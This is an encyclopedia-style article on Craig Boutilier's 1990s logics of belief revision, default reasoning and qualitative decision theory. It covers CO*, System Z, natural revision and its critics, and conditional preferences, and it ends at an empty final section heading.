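# Craig Boutilier's early work on belief revision and qualitative decision theory

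## Beliefs, default rules and the ordering of possible worlds

Craig Boutilier's early work on belief revision and qualitative decision theory is a family of formal logics from the 1990s that describe what an agent believes, what it would believe on learning something new, and what it prefers. Boutilier, a computer scientist, began the work as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto and continued it at the University of British Columbia. All the logics are based on an ordering of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every basic statement is either true or false. The logics of belief rank worlds from most to least plausible, and Boutilier later used an ordering of the same form for preference.

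Boutilier's thesis, *Conditional Logics for Default Reasoning and Belief Revision* (1992), addresses two problems that researchers had mostly treated separately. Default reasoning draws plausible conclusions from rules that have exceptions. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird will conclude that it flies, and will withdraw the conclusion on hearing that it is a penguin. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, and *Defeasible Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its study back to Aristotle. Belief revision is the problem of deciding which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. Boutilier argues that the two are formally very nearly the same process.

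### Rational changes of belief

A belief set contains all the factual statements an agent accepts and is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it also contains everything that follows from them. Suppose an agent believes that the grass is dry and that the grass is wet whenever the sprinkler is on. It then also believes that the sprinkler is off. If it learns that the sprinkler is on, it must give up either its belief that the grass is dry or its belief that the sprinkler always wets the grass, and logic alone does not determine which.

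Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM theory its name, proposed eight postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. Their guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up as little information as possible. K denotes the belief set and A the new information.

- Four postulates concern the form of the result. The revised set is closed under logical consequence and contains A. It is consistent unless A is itself a contradiction, and it does not depend on how A is worded.
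- Two deal with the easy case, in which A is consistent with K. The agent then simply adds A, draws the consequences and gives up nothing.
- Two relate revision by A to revision by "A and B". If B is consistent with the result of revising by A, then revising by both together gives the same beliefs as revising by A and then adding B.

The postulates rule out some methods of revision but allow more than one. They also place few constraints on how a series of revisions should proceed. *Sequences of Revisions* (Boutilier, 1992) addresses this problem.

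The Ramsey test, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, connects belief revision to conditional statements. Under the test, a person accepts "if A then B" exactly when they would believe B after revising their beliefs by A. A revision method and a complete list of accepted conditionals therefore determine each other. Boutilier concluded that, given the test, revision and conditional logic are virtually the same subject, so he set out to build a logic with a suitable conditional that would also be a logic of revision.

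### The logics CO and CO*

Adam Grove had shown in 1988 that an ordering of possible worlds can represent AGM revision. Boutilier turned this representation into a logical language. He introduced the logic CO in *Inaccessible Worlds and Irrelevance*, a 1991 paper on default reasoning, and applied its extension CO* to revision the following year.

A model of CO consists of a set of worlds and a relation between them, "v is at least as plausible as w". The relation is transitive. It is also connected, which means that of any two worlds at least one is at least as plausible as the other. Ties are allowed, so the worlds fall into tiers. The language adds two operators to ordinary propositional logic:

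- □A is true at a world w when A is true at every world at least as plausible as w, including w itself.
- ■A is true at w when A is true at all the remaining worlds, which are those strictly less plausible than w. (Boutilier prints a box with a left-pointing arrow above it.)

Standard modal logic has only □. With both operators a formula can reach the whole model: □A ∧ ■A means that A is true at every world. Abbreviate this as "all A", and write "some A" when A is true at one world or more. Boutilier could then define the conditional instead of adding it as a new primitive:

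A ⇒ B  =  all ¬A  ∨  some (A ∧ □(A ⊃ B))

Here A ⊃ B is the material conditional, false only where A is true and B is false. The left half of the definition covers the trivial case where A is true in no world. The right half requires a world where A and B are both true, and B must also be true in every world at least as plausible where A is true. Put simply, B is true in the most plausible worlds where A is true. When the ordering ranks worlds by how normal they are, A ⇒ B means "A normally implies B".

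The definition is worded indirectly because there may be no most plausible A-world. In *A Logic for Revision and Subjunctive Queries* (1992), Boutilier borrowed an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone six feet tall considers the sentence "If I were over seven feet tall, I would play basketball." Heights nearer to six feet are more plausible, so a world where this person is an inch over seven feet is less plausible than one where they are half an inch over, and so on without end. If the definition covered only the most plausible of these worlds, there would be none to check, and both the sentence and its opposite, "I would not play basketball", would be trivially true. Boutilier's definition requires only that there be some point in the sequence from which the person plays basketball in every more plausible world where they are over seven feet. If there is such a point, the original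 sentence is true and its opposite is false.

CO* adds one requirement, that every logically possible world appear somewhere in the ordering, however far down. It also gives the means to state that an agent believes a given set of statements *and nothing more*, a notion Boutilier took from Hector Levesque's work on "only knowing". If KB is the conjunction of the statements, the formula is

O(KB)  =  all (KB ⊃ (□KB ∧ ■¬KB))

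If KB is true at a world, it is also true at every world at least as plausible and false at every less plausible world. The KB-worlds are therefore exactly the most plausible worlds.

The addition changes which conclusions can be derived. Suppose all an agent believes is B, and someone asks whether B would still hold if an unrelated statement A were true. The answer should be yes, since A contradicts nothing the agent believes. But this does not follow from the premise alone that the agent believes B, because the agent may also believe other things, including that A is false. In CO*, A ⇒ B follows from O(B), which states that B is all the agent believes. It also follows that A ⇒ C is *not* accepted for an unrelated C, since the top tier contains A-worlds with C and A-worlds without it. Lewis's logic of counterfactuals cannot express O(B), and earlier AI systems for hypothetical questions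 had handled it with mechanisms outside the logic.

Boutilier proved that the revision methods obtainable from CO* models are exactly those that satisfy the eight AGM postulates. Revising K by A starts from an ordering whose top tier is the set of K-worlds, and the new beliefs are whatever holds in the most plausible A-worlds. The postulates follow from this construction. If A is consistent with K, the most plausible A-worlds are already in the top tier, so no belief is lost. If some of the most plausible A-worlds are B-worlds, those are also the most plausible worlds for "A and B", which gives the two postulates about conjunctions. Because every logically possible world has a place in the ordering, only a contradictory A can lead to contradictory beliefs. Boutilier and Becher (1995) note in *Abduction as belief revision* that one of the conjunction postulates fails if the ordering is not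 connected.

Gärdenfors had found an obstacle to combining revision and conditionals in this way. He proved that if belief sets may contain conditionals that obey the Ramsey test, only trivial systems satisfy all the AGM postulates. Boutilier responded by restricting the postulate that a consistent addition removes nothing. He held that it cannot be right for belief sets that include conditionals, and the example above supports him. The agent who believes only B rejects "if A then C". If it now learns C, which contradicts none of its factual beliefs, it should accept "if A then C" and so give up something it held before. The postulate still holds for factual beliefs, which are the ones the theorem covers.

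### Default reasoning as revision of expectations

In CO*, the conditionals for revision and for default rules have the same definition, and only the reading of the ordering changes, from plausibility to normality. *Unifying default reasoning and belief revision in a modal framework* (Boutilier 1994) is the journal-length statement of this connection. Each default rule A ⇒ B gives rise to an expectation, the material conditional A ⊃ B. An agent that knows nothing about a particular case believes all its expectations. When it learns facts about the case, it revises this set of beliefs, and the resulting beliefs are its default conclusions. Gärdenfors and Makinson developed a closely related idea.

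Read as strict statements, the rules "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" imply that the animal in question is not a penguin, since a penguin would have to both fly and not fly. An agent can reasonably expect this before it has any facts about the animal. If it then learns that the animal is a penguin, it has to drop an expectation, and the ordering of worlds determines which one.

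The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a theory of belief change yields a separate relation of defeasible consequence for each initial belief set, not the single relation independent of anyone's viewpoint that one might hope for. Boutilier takes default expectations as the starting beliefs, which fixes one such relation for a given ordering of possible worlds, but a different ordering gives another.

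In *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern criticize Boutilier's 1992 work as an instance of a confusion between two conditionals. "After learning A, the agent will believe B" describes the agent, while "B holds in the most preferred A-worlds" describes an ordering of worlds, and a claim about what is normal may be something the agent learns about the world. Friedman and Halpern accept that the two conditionals are closely connected in systems like Boutilier's, but hold that they have different properties and need different symbols. The distinction makes no difference for a single revision by a factual statement, since both conditionals give the same answer. It matters when the consequent is itself a conditional, because the truth of that conditional depends on the agent's ordering after the revision, which the AGM postulates do not determine.

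### Penguins, green birds and System Z

Some conclusions in the penguin example follow from the three rules and CO* alone. In the most normal penguin worlds, the animal is a bird and does not fly. Those worlds are therefore also the most normal worlds for "penguin and bird", so an animal known to be both normally does not fly. The more specific rule takes precedence without anyone assigning it a higher priority. In the most normal bird worlds, the animal flies, so it also follows that birds are normally not penguins.

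These conclusions hold in every ordering that satisfies the rules. To choose a single ordering, Boutilier used System Z, a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1990. System Z first ranks the rules, giving a rule rank 0 if some world confirms it (both its condition and its conclusion are true there) without violating any rule in the set. "Birds fly" gets rank 0 because a world with a flying bird that is not a penguin meets this test. Both penguin rules fail it. A world with a penguin that is a bird must violate either "birds fly" or "penguins do not fly". A world with a flightless penguin must violate either "birds fly" or "penguins are birds". System Z then sets aside "birds fly" and repeats the test with the remaining rules. A world with a flightless penguin that is a bird now confirms both without violating either, so both get rank 1.

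A world that violates no rule has rank 0. Any other world's rank is one higher than that of the highest-ranked rule it violates. Worlds with lower ranks are more normal.

| World | Rules violated | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bird nor penguin, flying or not | none | 0 |
| Bird, not a penguin, flies | none | 0 |
| Bird, not a penguin, does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| Penguin, bird, does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
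| Penguin, bird, flies | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| Penguin, not a bird, does not fly | penguins are birds | 2 |
| Penguin, not a bird, flies | both penguin rules | 2 |

In the most normal penguin world, which has rank 1, the penguin is a bird that does not fly. An agent who revises its beliefs after learning "penguin" gives up the expectation that birds fly and keeps the other two.

The three rules alone do not imply that a *green* bird normally flies. They are consistent with an ordering in which the most normal birds are brown and fly, while green birds are less normal and mostly do not fly. "Birds fly" is true in that ordering because it concerns only the most normal birds. Greenness could be exceptional in the same way as being a penguin, and a logic that allows for exceptional penguins must also allow for this. This difficulty is known as the problem of irrelevance, and System Z removes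 it. Colour appears in none of the rules, so every world in the table splits into a green version and a non-green version of the same rank. Green birds that fly have rank 0 and those that do not have rank 1, so it follows that green birds normally fly.

System Z succeeds because it makes every world as normal as the rules permit. Boutilier defined this preference for "worlds as normal as possible" directly on the models of his logic, without reference to any particular set of rules, and proved that it gives the same conclusions as System Z. He also showed how to write it inside CO*. This requires the operator ■, because default rules push worlds down the ordering, and a formula that pulls worlds up has to limit what is true at the less normal ones. He first tried adding, for each rule "A normally implies B", a companion statement that *all* worlds with A and B are among the most normal A-worlds.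 This works for birds alone but fails for two unrelated rules, "A normally implies B" and "C normally implies D". The companion to the A rule would place a world with A, B and C but without D level with the most normal C-worlds, which contradicts the C rule. The working version applies the companion statement to whole tiers of the ranking instead of single rules.

System Z also fails to support some reasonable conclusions. If we add the rule that birds have wings, it does not follow that penguins have wings. Boutilier explains why in *What is a Default Priority?* A normal penguin already violates "birds fly", a rule of rank 0, so its world has rank 1. Violating another rule of rank 0 adds no penalty, so wingless penguins are considered as normal as winged ones. The same problem arises with unrelated rules. Given "if it rains I walk to school" and "if it is Friday I have a meeting", we cannot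 conclude that there is a meeting on a rainy Friday when the speaker did not walk. Boutilier's remedy combined Pearl's ranks with a proposal by Gerhard Brewka, keeping as many rules within each rank as consistency allows. It then follows that penguins have wings.

The same paper used belief revision to correct a common reading of System Z, on which a rule's rank is its priority in a conflict. In one of Boutilier's examples, the material conditional of a rank 1 rule logically implies that of a rank 0 rule. Any world that violates the rank 0 rule therefore also violates the rank 1 rule, so the rank 0 rule cannot sensibly have the lower priority. A rule's priority depends instead on the degree of normality of the most normal world that violates it. In the AGM theory this is the rule's entrenchment, the agent's reluctance to give up the corresponding expectation. With priorities defined this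 way, Boutilier proved that the conclusions of System Z are exactly the beliefs that result from revising the expectations by the known facts. This result is the strongest support for the claim that default reasoning is a form of revision, since it covers a method that Pearl had devised without AGM in mind.

### Other logics of the time

Several groups had been working on conditional default rules from different starting points. Ernest Adams and Pearl read "A normally implies B" to mean that the probability of B given A is arbitrarily close to one. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* started from general patterns of inference and orderings of states. Boutilier's *Conditional Logics of Normality as Modal Systems* (1990) showed that his logics of normality were equivalent to extensions of S4, a standard modal logic, and that two recent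 conditional logics were fragments of them. For simple rules, with no conditional inside another, CO* permits exactly the same inferences as the logic of high probabilities. Boutilier and Becher also list Daniel Lehmann's preferential and rational consequence relations among the equivalent systems.

Agreement among such different approaches is some evidence that they had found a real core of default reasoning. They also shared a weakness. Without additional machinery, none of them could conclude that green birds fly. Not everyone accepted that a default should behave like a material conditional until something overrides it. James Delgrande, who had worked on conditional default logics in the 1980s, later developed an alternative. His *Weak Conditional Logics of Normality* treats a default as more like a rule that leads from premises to a conclusion.

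In the framework of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, normality attaches to the premise of a conditional as a whole and cannot be expressed inside a larger formula. In *Defeasible Modalities*, Britz and Varzinczak (2013) credit Boutilier's modal approach with overcoming this limit. They object that his ordering has no effect on other modal operators added to the language, such as operators for actions or obligations. In their example, a light switch may fail because the bulb has already blown, so that the situation was abnormal from the start, or because flipping the switch causes an overload, so that the action itself goes wrong. Boutilier's conditional can express that in normal situations flipping the switch turns on the light. To express that the light comes on in the most normal *outcomes* of flipping it, whatever the situation beforehand, Britz and Varzinczak had to let the ordering change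 the meaning of the action operator.

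## Changing beliefs repeatedly while keeping conditional beliefs

The AGM postulates determine what an agent believes after learning A, but they leave its next revision almost unconstrained. The most plausible A-worlds become the top tier of the new ordering, and the agent may rank all the other worlds as it likes. That ranking determines how the agent revises when new information contradicts its beliefs and, by the Ramsey test, many of its conditional beliefs. Suppose someone expects the car to start, but believes that if it does not start, the battery is flat. The postulates allow this person, on learning that it is raining in Paris, to switch to believing that if the car does not start, the tank is empty.

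Boutilier gave fault diagnosis as a practical reason why an agent needs a rule that turns its old ordering into a new one. In his example, one test suggests that component 1 is faulty, and a later test points to component 2 instead. The agent cannot sensibly revise once by the conjunction of the two results, because they conflict. It also should not simply discard the first result, because it may affect how the agent takes in the second.

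The simplest rule allows only two tiers, one for the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs and one for all the rest. Boutilier called this paranoid revision. The belief set then determines the whole ordering, so repeated revision raises no further problem. But if new information contradicts any of the agent's beliefs, the agent is left believing only that information and its consequences. Boutilier found no natural way to extend the idea to orderings with more tiers.

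### Natural revision

In *Revision Sequences and Nested Conditionals* (1993), Boutilier proposed natural revision, which first appeared in the 1992 report. When the agent learns A, it moves the most plausible A-worlds to the top and leaves the order of all other worlds unchanged. The journal version, *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs* (1995), calls the same method minimal conditional revision.

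Its central theorem describes what happens to a conditional belief "if B then C" when the agent learns A:

- If the agent now believes that B is false, it accepts "if B then C" exactly when it did before.
- Otherwise, it accepts "if B then C" exactly when it previously accepted "if A and B then C".

In the first case, none of the worlds that moved is a B-world, so the most plausible B-worlds are the same as before. In the second case, some of the worlds that moved are B-worlds, and these are the most plausible worlds where both A and B are true.

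No AGM revision method can keep more conditional beliefs than natural revision. When B is consistent with what the agent believes after learning A, the postulates require that learning B next give the same beliefs as learning "A and B" at once. Methods can differ only when the agent believes, after learning A, that B is false. In those cases, natural revision leaves what the agent would believe on learning B unchanged. The agent therefore keeps its belief about the flat battery after hearing the news from Paris.

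The order of revisions affects what the agent ends up believing. Suppose an agent learns A, then B, then C, where B and C are each consistent with its beliefs after A but not with each other. Natural revision goes back to the last point at which C was consistent with the agent's beliefs, so the result is the original beliefs revised by "A and C". If the agent learns C before B, the result is the original beliefs revised by "A and B". Boutilier proved that every sequence of revisions reduces to a single revision of the original beliefs by a conjunction of some of the propositions learned. By the Ramsey test, a nested conditional such as "if A, then if B then C" is therefore equivalent to one without nesting.

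To find the right conjunction, the agent goes down the ranks, checking each for a world where the new information is true. Each check is a satisfiability test, and the number of tests grows linearly with the number of ranks. A revision adds at most one rank, so the number of tests grows slowly, although a single test can take a lot of computation.

Information that drops out of the belief set can still affect later beliefs. In the diagnosis example, the worlds where component 1 is faulty stay just below the top after the second test. If the agent then learns that the second diagnosis was wrong, it goes back to believing that component 1 is faulty.

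Like Boutilier's account of a single revision, natural revision avoids Gärdenfors's triviality result by applying the AGM postulates only to factual beliefs. Suppose a coin is in the left, middle or right box, and the agent has no opinion about which. If it learns "left or middle" and then "left", it ranks the middle box above the right one, so it accepts "if the coin is not in the left box, it is in the middle one". If it learns "left" straight away, it still ranks the middle and right boxes equally and does not accept this conditional. Its factual beliefs are the same in both cases, so if the postulates also applied to conditionals, its conditional beliefs would have to be the same too.

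### The red bird

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl raised the best-known objection to natural revision, which Booth and Meyer (2006) retell in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. An agent sees a strange animal that appears to be a bird. As the animal comes closer, the agent sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. It seems the agent should still believe the animal is red, but natural revision drops this belief.

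At the start, the agent considers it more plausible that the animal is a bird than that it is not, and has no belief about its colour. The table shows this starting order and the orders after the agent learns "red" under natural revision and two alternatives. Rank 0 is the most plausible.

| World | Start | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird, not red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
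| Red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Not red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

When the agent learns "not a bird", only the last two rows matter. Under natural revision they are tied, so the agent again has no opinion about the animal's colour. If the expert had spoken before the agent saw the colour, the agent would have ended up believing, under natural revision, that the animal is red and not a bird.

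Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak introduced in the 1990s, moves every red world above every world that is not red and keeps the order within each group. Booth and Meyer's restrained revision moves the most plausible red worlds to the top, as natural revision does, and otherwise only breaks ties in favour of red. Both methods leave the agent believing that the animal is red. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, still lists all three among the main policies for repeated revision.

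Darwiche and Pearl held that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect conditional beliefs, and they added four of their own. Suppose the agent learns A and then B:

- C1: if B implies A, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only B.
- C2: if B implies that A is false, the same holds.
- C3: if learning B alone would lead the agent to believe A, it believes A after learning A and then B.
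- C4: if learning B alone would not lead it to believe that A is false, learning A and then B does not either.

C1 preserves the ordering among A-worlds, and C2 preserves it among the other worlds. C3 and C4 ensure that no A-world becomes less plausible relative to a world where A is false. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann pointed out that C2 contradicts the AGM postulates if the belief set alone determines the result of a revision. Darwiche and Pearl removed the conflict by reformulating their theory so that the result can depend on the whole ordering.

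Natural revision satisfies all four postulates, so they do not rule out the result that Darwiche and Pearl objected to. Booth and Meyer therefore proposed a stronger condition: if learning B alone would leave A possible, the agent should believe A after learning A and then B. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher independently proposed the same condition. Natural revision violates this condition, and of the methods that satisfy it along with C1 and C2, restrained revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most.

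These conditions still allow many revision methods. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) argues that this is a problem in safety-critical applications, where the outcome should be predictable. It represents both beliefs and evidence as preference relations and adds postulates that together determine a unique result.

### Evidence against existing rules

One possible defence of natural revision is that new evidence need not outrank the rules an agent already has. Suppose an agent expects Mary to come to a party, has no opinion about Ted, and believes that if Mary stays away, Ted will too. It hears that Ted is there, and then that Mary is not. Under natural revision the agent follows its existing rule and concludes that Ted is not there after all, whereas under lexicographic revision it still believes the report that he is.

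Booth and Meyer give an example in which an older belief should be kept over a newer one. Visitors to a wildlife park see a red creature too far away to identify. A local tells them that, since it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is clearly not a bird. The visitors should keep believing it is red, which they saw for themselves, and give up what the local told them. Lexicographic revision does the opposite, because the local's statement is more recent than the first sighting. Natural and restrained revision both give the right answer.

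This defence does not cover the red bird case, where the agent has no rule connecting an animal's kind with its colour. It accepts neither "if it is not a bird, it is red" nor "if it is not a bird, it is not red". When natural revision leaves the agent with no opinion about the colour again, it preserves only that lack of opinion, not a conditional belief. Restrained revision still keeps "red" in the bird case, and it gives the same result as natural revision in the party case because there are no relevant ties to break.

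This also limits what we can conclude from Boutilier's theorem. Restrained revision preserves every strict ranking that natural revision preserves and only adds distinctions between tied worlds, so it keeps every conditional belief that natural revision keeps. Natural revision makes the smaller change only if gaining a conditional belief counts as a change to avoid, as losing one does. In the red bird example, it is hard to see why an agent should avoid gaining one.

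Intuitions are less clear when an existing belief does connect the two reports. In another of Darwiche and Pearl's examples, an agent believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. It receives persuasive evidence against John and then persuasive evidence against Mary. With natural or restrained revision, the agent concludes that Mary did it alone, while with lexicographic revision it concludes that both did it. Darwiche and Pearl thought the agent should believe that both were involved. Their answer depends on treating the two pieces of evidence as stronger than the belief that there was only one murderer, and an ordering of worlds doesn't determine whether they are.

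### How firmly to believe new information

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, argue that the whole discussion lacks a description of the situation in which revision takes place. Boutilier justified natural revision as the smallest change to the ordering, but they object that he gave no scenario in which that change would be reasonable. They argue that a theory has to specify whether the agent knows its observations are true or only believes them, and how firmly it believes them. If the agent knows that the animal is red, no later report about the animal's kind should remove that knowledge. If observations compete with existing beliefs, the agent should sometimes refuse to accept them. Friedman and Halpern make the same criticism of Darwiche and Pearl and of most of the field.

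They also doubt that learning something one already believes should have no effect. Suppose an agent believes both P and Q, and believes Q more strongly. If it learns that one of them is false, it gives up P. But if someone had first confirmed P, the agent might reasonably have given up Q instead. Under natural revision the confirmation makes no difference, because P is already true in all the worlds the agent considers most plausible.

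Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, from 1988, provide a way to represent such differences in strength. A ranking function κ assigns each world a number that measures how surprising it would be, with 0 for worlds that would not be surprising at all. The rank of a statement A, written κ(A), is the lowest rank of any A-world. An agent believes A with firmness α if κ(A) is 0 and κ(¬A) is α. To revise by A with a chosen firmness α, the agent computes a new rank for each world w:

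- κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true at w
- κ(w) − κ(¬A) + α, if A is false at w

The worlds in each group shift by the same amount, so the differences in rank within the group stay the same. Darwiche and Pearl's method uses this calculation with a firmness of 1 for information the agent did not already believe. In the bird example, learning "red" gives rank 0 to the world where the animal is a red bird, rank 1 to the worlds where it is only a bird or only red, and rank 2 to the world where it is neither. If the agent then learns "not a bird", it still believes that the animal is red.

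The calculation needs distances between ranks and a firmness for each new piece of information, which Boutilier's orderings don't include. Boutilier acknowledged that diagnosis would probably need such degrees, so that a conflicting test could reduce confidence in the first hypothesis instead of overriding it. He discussed numerical versions as generalizations of natural revision. The purely qualitative method has the advantage that nobody has to supply the numbers. The choice of numbers can also be arbitrary, and Friedman and Halpern ask why an agent should believe new information with the minimum degree of firmness, as Darwiche and Pearl's method requires.

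Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, describes the kind of scenario that Friedman and Halpern found missing. Bruno believes that his cat has escaped from a railway station and is outside. He hears meowing under a pickup truck. Then someone from the station calls to say the cat is in one of its rooms. Bruno should still believe that he heard meowing. In a second version, he instead sees something under the truck that moves like a cat, and he takes it for a cat because his own is missing in that area. After the call, he should no longer be sure that it was a cat.

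In both stories, the agent learns X, learns Y, and then learns that X is false. No method that receives only these three statements can be right in both. Natural revision gives the right answer in the second story, and Liberatore concludes that it suits information the agent accepts only under current conditions. For information that holds whatever else turns out to be true, the agent should use lexicographic revision, which moves all Y-worlds above all the others. By this standard, natural revision is wrong for the red bird, since the agent saw the colour directly. It would be right if the agent had inferred the colour from the belief that the animal was a bird.

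### Whether the agent reaches the truth

Another way to judge a revision method is by whether an agent using it eventually identifies the actual world. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) apply this test to natural revision, which they call minimal revision, in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* Their agent receives an endless series of true observations that includes everything observable, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the actual world for good.

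Natural revision sometimes fails where simpler methods succeed. Suppose one illness causes only a fever, a second causes only a rash, and a third causes both, and the agent learns which symptoms are present but never which are absent. To identify either of the first two illnesses, it has to rank both above the third from the start. If the patient has the third illness, the agent then alternates forever between believing in the first and the second as reports of fever and rash alternate. Eliminating every illness inconsistent with an observation gives the right answer after one report of each symptom, and so does lexicographic revision. Restrained revision fails in the same way as natural revision, because the third illness is never tied with the others.

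Baccini and colleagues also prove that natural revision succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of observations that singles it out and the agent starts by treating all worlds as equally plausible. With finitely many worlds, it also succeeds if the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true. Not all of these results hold if some observations may be mistaken.

*Iterated belief revision* (2025) shows that an agent that starts with all worlds tied can reach any ordering by natural revision, so the failure is not due to a limit on which orderings the method can produce. The agent revises by a description of the intended bottom tier, then of the tier above it, and so on, placing each tier on top of the previous ones. It cannot undo these revisions, because natural revision splits tiers but never merges them. With Spohn's method, an agent can reverse a revision by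 restoring the earlier firmness.

### Learning a new conditional

In *Revision by Conditional Beliefs*, Boutilier and Goldszmidt (1993) consider an agent that learns a conditional, "if P then A", either as a default rule or as a policy for future revisions. They characterize which conditionals hold afterwards and suggest that the method could help with learning new defaults.

An agent cannot always accept a new conditional "if P, then A" by revising with the material conditional P ⊃ A. Suppose the agent believes that an animal is not red and learns "if it is red, it is a bird". The material conditional is true in every world where the animal is not red, so the agent already believes it and natural revision changes nothing. The agent may still have no opinion about whether a red animal would be a bird. To accept the new conditional, it has to rank some world where P and A are both true as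 more plausible than every world where P is true and A is false.

As Liberatore describes it, the method Jake Chandler and Richard Booth proposed in 2020 has two steps. The agent first revises by P ⊃ A. If it still does not accept "if P then A", it makes the smallest further change needed to accept it. Liberatore objects that the first step treats worlds where P is false like worlds that confirm the rule, although the rule does not apply to them.

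The agent can keep the worlds where P is false level with the worlds that confirm the rule or with the ones that violate it, and Liberatore proves that both are minimal changes to the ordering. To choose between them, Liberatore adds a principle of "naivety", under which every world stays as plausible as the information received so far allows. The worlds where P is false then keep their positions, and the ones that violate the rule become less plausible.

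## Deriving goals from preferences and expectations without numbers

Planning programs usually start from a goal, a condition that the agent has to make true. Suppose a user tells a robot to have parts A and B at a loading bay by 5 pm, and part B is missing. The robot could deliver A alone, bring substitute parts or wait until next week, but the goal doesn't specify which is best. Decision theory solves this by assigning each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good the outcome is. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

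Users rarely have such numbers to give. Boutilier proposed using orderings instead in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), and gave the proofs in a longer report, *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994). In the report, he notes that calibrating a user's preferences takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds. With 20 basic statements, there are more than a million possible worlds.

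### Preferences with exceptions

"Ideally B given A", written I(B | A), means that B is true in the most preferred worlds where A is true. The formal definition is the same as for default rules, except that □ now refers to the worlds at least as *preferred* as the current one.

Preferences can have exceptions, just as default rules can. A user can, without contradiction, prefer coffee to tea in general, tea if the coffee would be delayed, and coffee despite the delay if it is late at night.

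Some combinations of preferences have consequences the user may not intend. Suppose someone wants an umbrella when it rains, but no umbrella when it rains and they drive. It follows that in the rain they would ideally walk. They have an umbrella in all the best rainy worlds. If they drove in one of those worlds, it would also be among the best worlds with rain and driving, but they have no umbrella in any of those, which is a contradiction. Yet a person who likes driving in the rain could state both preferences without seeming to contradict themselves. Boutilier explains that "I want my umbrella if it's raining" may express an *expected* preference, where the speaker usually cannot get a lift and takes that for granted.

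### What to do given the facts

I(B | A) and A do not together entail I(B), an unconditional preference for B, because I(B) concerns the best worlds of all, and A may be false in those. Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer had objected that, for this reason, David Lewis's logic of conditional obligation gave no way to infer what someone actually ought to do. The objection also applies to Boutilier's logic of preference, which he showed to be equivalent to Lewis's.

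Boutilier's 1993 paper, *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, uses a standard puzzle to show how to work out what someone should do given the known facts. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she does not, she ought not to call. She does not buy it. In the best worlds overall, she buys the ticket and calls, but in the best worlds where she has no ticket, she does not call. To find out what Arabella should do now, Boutilier looks only at the best worlds where all the known facts are true. In his notation, B ought to be true if I(B | KB) holds, where KB is the conjunction of those facts.

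Boutilier rejects the disputed inference as a law of logic because it would rule out exceptions. Under such a law, someone driving in the rain would have to take an umbrella because it is raining and leave it behind because they are driving.

His answer has the same problem as the green birds example. If we add that it is raining, it no longer follows that Arabella should not call, since rain might make a difference. Boutilier again uses System Z, this time assuming that every world is as desirable as the stated preferences allow.

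Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl argued that worlds should instead tend towards indifference. Boutilier replied that an ordering has no neutral point, since it only compares outcomes with one another. In an example he gave to defend his own assumption, a user wants blemished parts painted, and painting requires moving some equipment to one of three places. Under System Z all three places are equally good, so the robot can use any of them. Ranking some of them lower would make the robot avoid places the user never objected to.

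Boutilier concedes that System Z's problem with unrelated rules also arises with preferences. Suppose a robot's user wants coffee and, separately, sorted mail. Under System Z, if the coffee machine is broken, the robot has no reason to sort the mail. The remedies used in default reasoning also work for preferences.

### Preferences with everything else equal

Wellman and Doyle's earlier account, in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), avoids this problem. They count a condition as a goal if any outcome where it holds is at least as desirable as the outcome that differs only in lacking it. Such a ceteris paribus ("all else equal") preference for sorted mail applies separately when the coffee machine works and when it is broken, so it still holds after the machine breaks.

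Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, show why we cannot simply compare every outcome that has a feature with every outcome that lacks it. Suppose every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. Then a well-paid job with long hours and a badly paid job with short hours must be equally good, because each is at least as good as the other, so a person with both preferences cannot express that they care more about money.

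Boutilier thought that even ceteris paribus preferences were too demanding, because few realistic goals hold in all circumstances. In Wellman and Doyle's own example, a person who wants to wear a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather has neither wearing it nor leaving it off as a goal. They suggest restricting the goal to rainy outcomes or replacing it with a more basic one, such as staying dry. Boutilier objected that such a restriction must list every exception in advance, and that even "thou shalt not kill" has exceptions, such as self-defence. His conditional preferences hold "all else being normal", so a user can state the general preference first and add exceptions later.

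In exchange, Boutilier gives up the guarantee that achieving a goal never makes things worse if nothing else changes. Ceteris paribus goals have this guarantee whatever the circumstances, whereas achieving something that is merely ideal in normal circumstances can make things worse. The guarantee is limited, because an action that achieves the goal may also have bad side effects, and whether anything else has changed depends on which features we use to describe outcomes. McGeachie and Doyle, in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, later gave algorithms that convert ceteris paribus preferences into numerical utilities when the features are a finite set of yes-or-no properties.

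### From facts to actions

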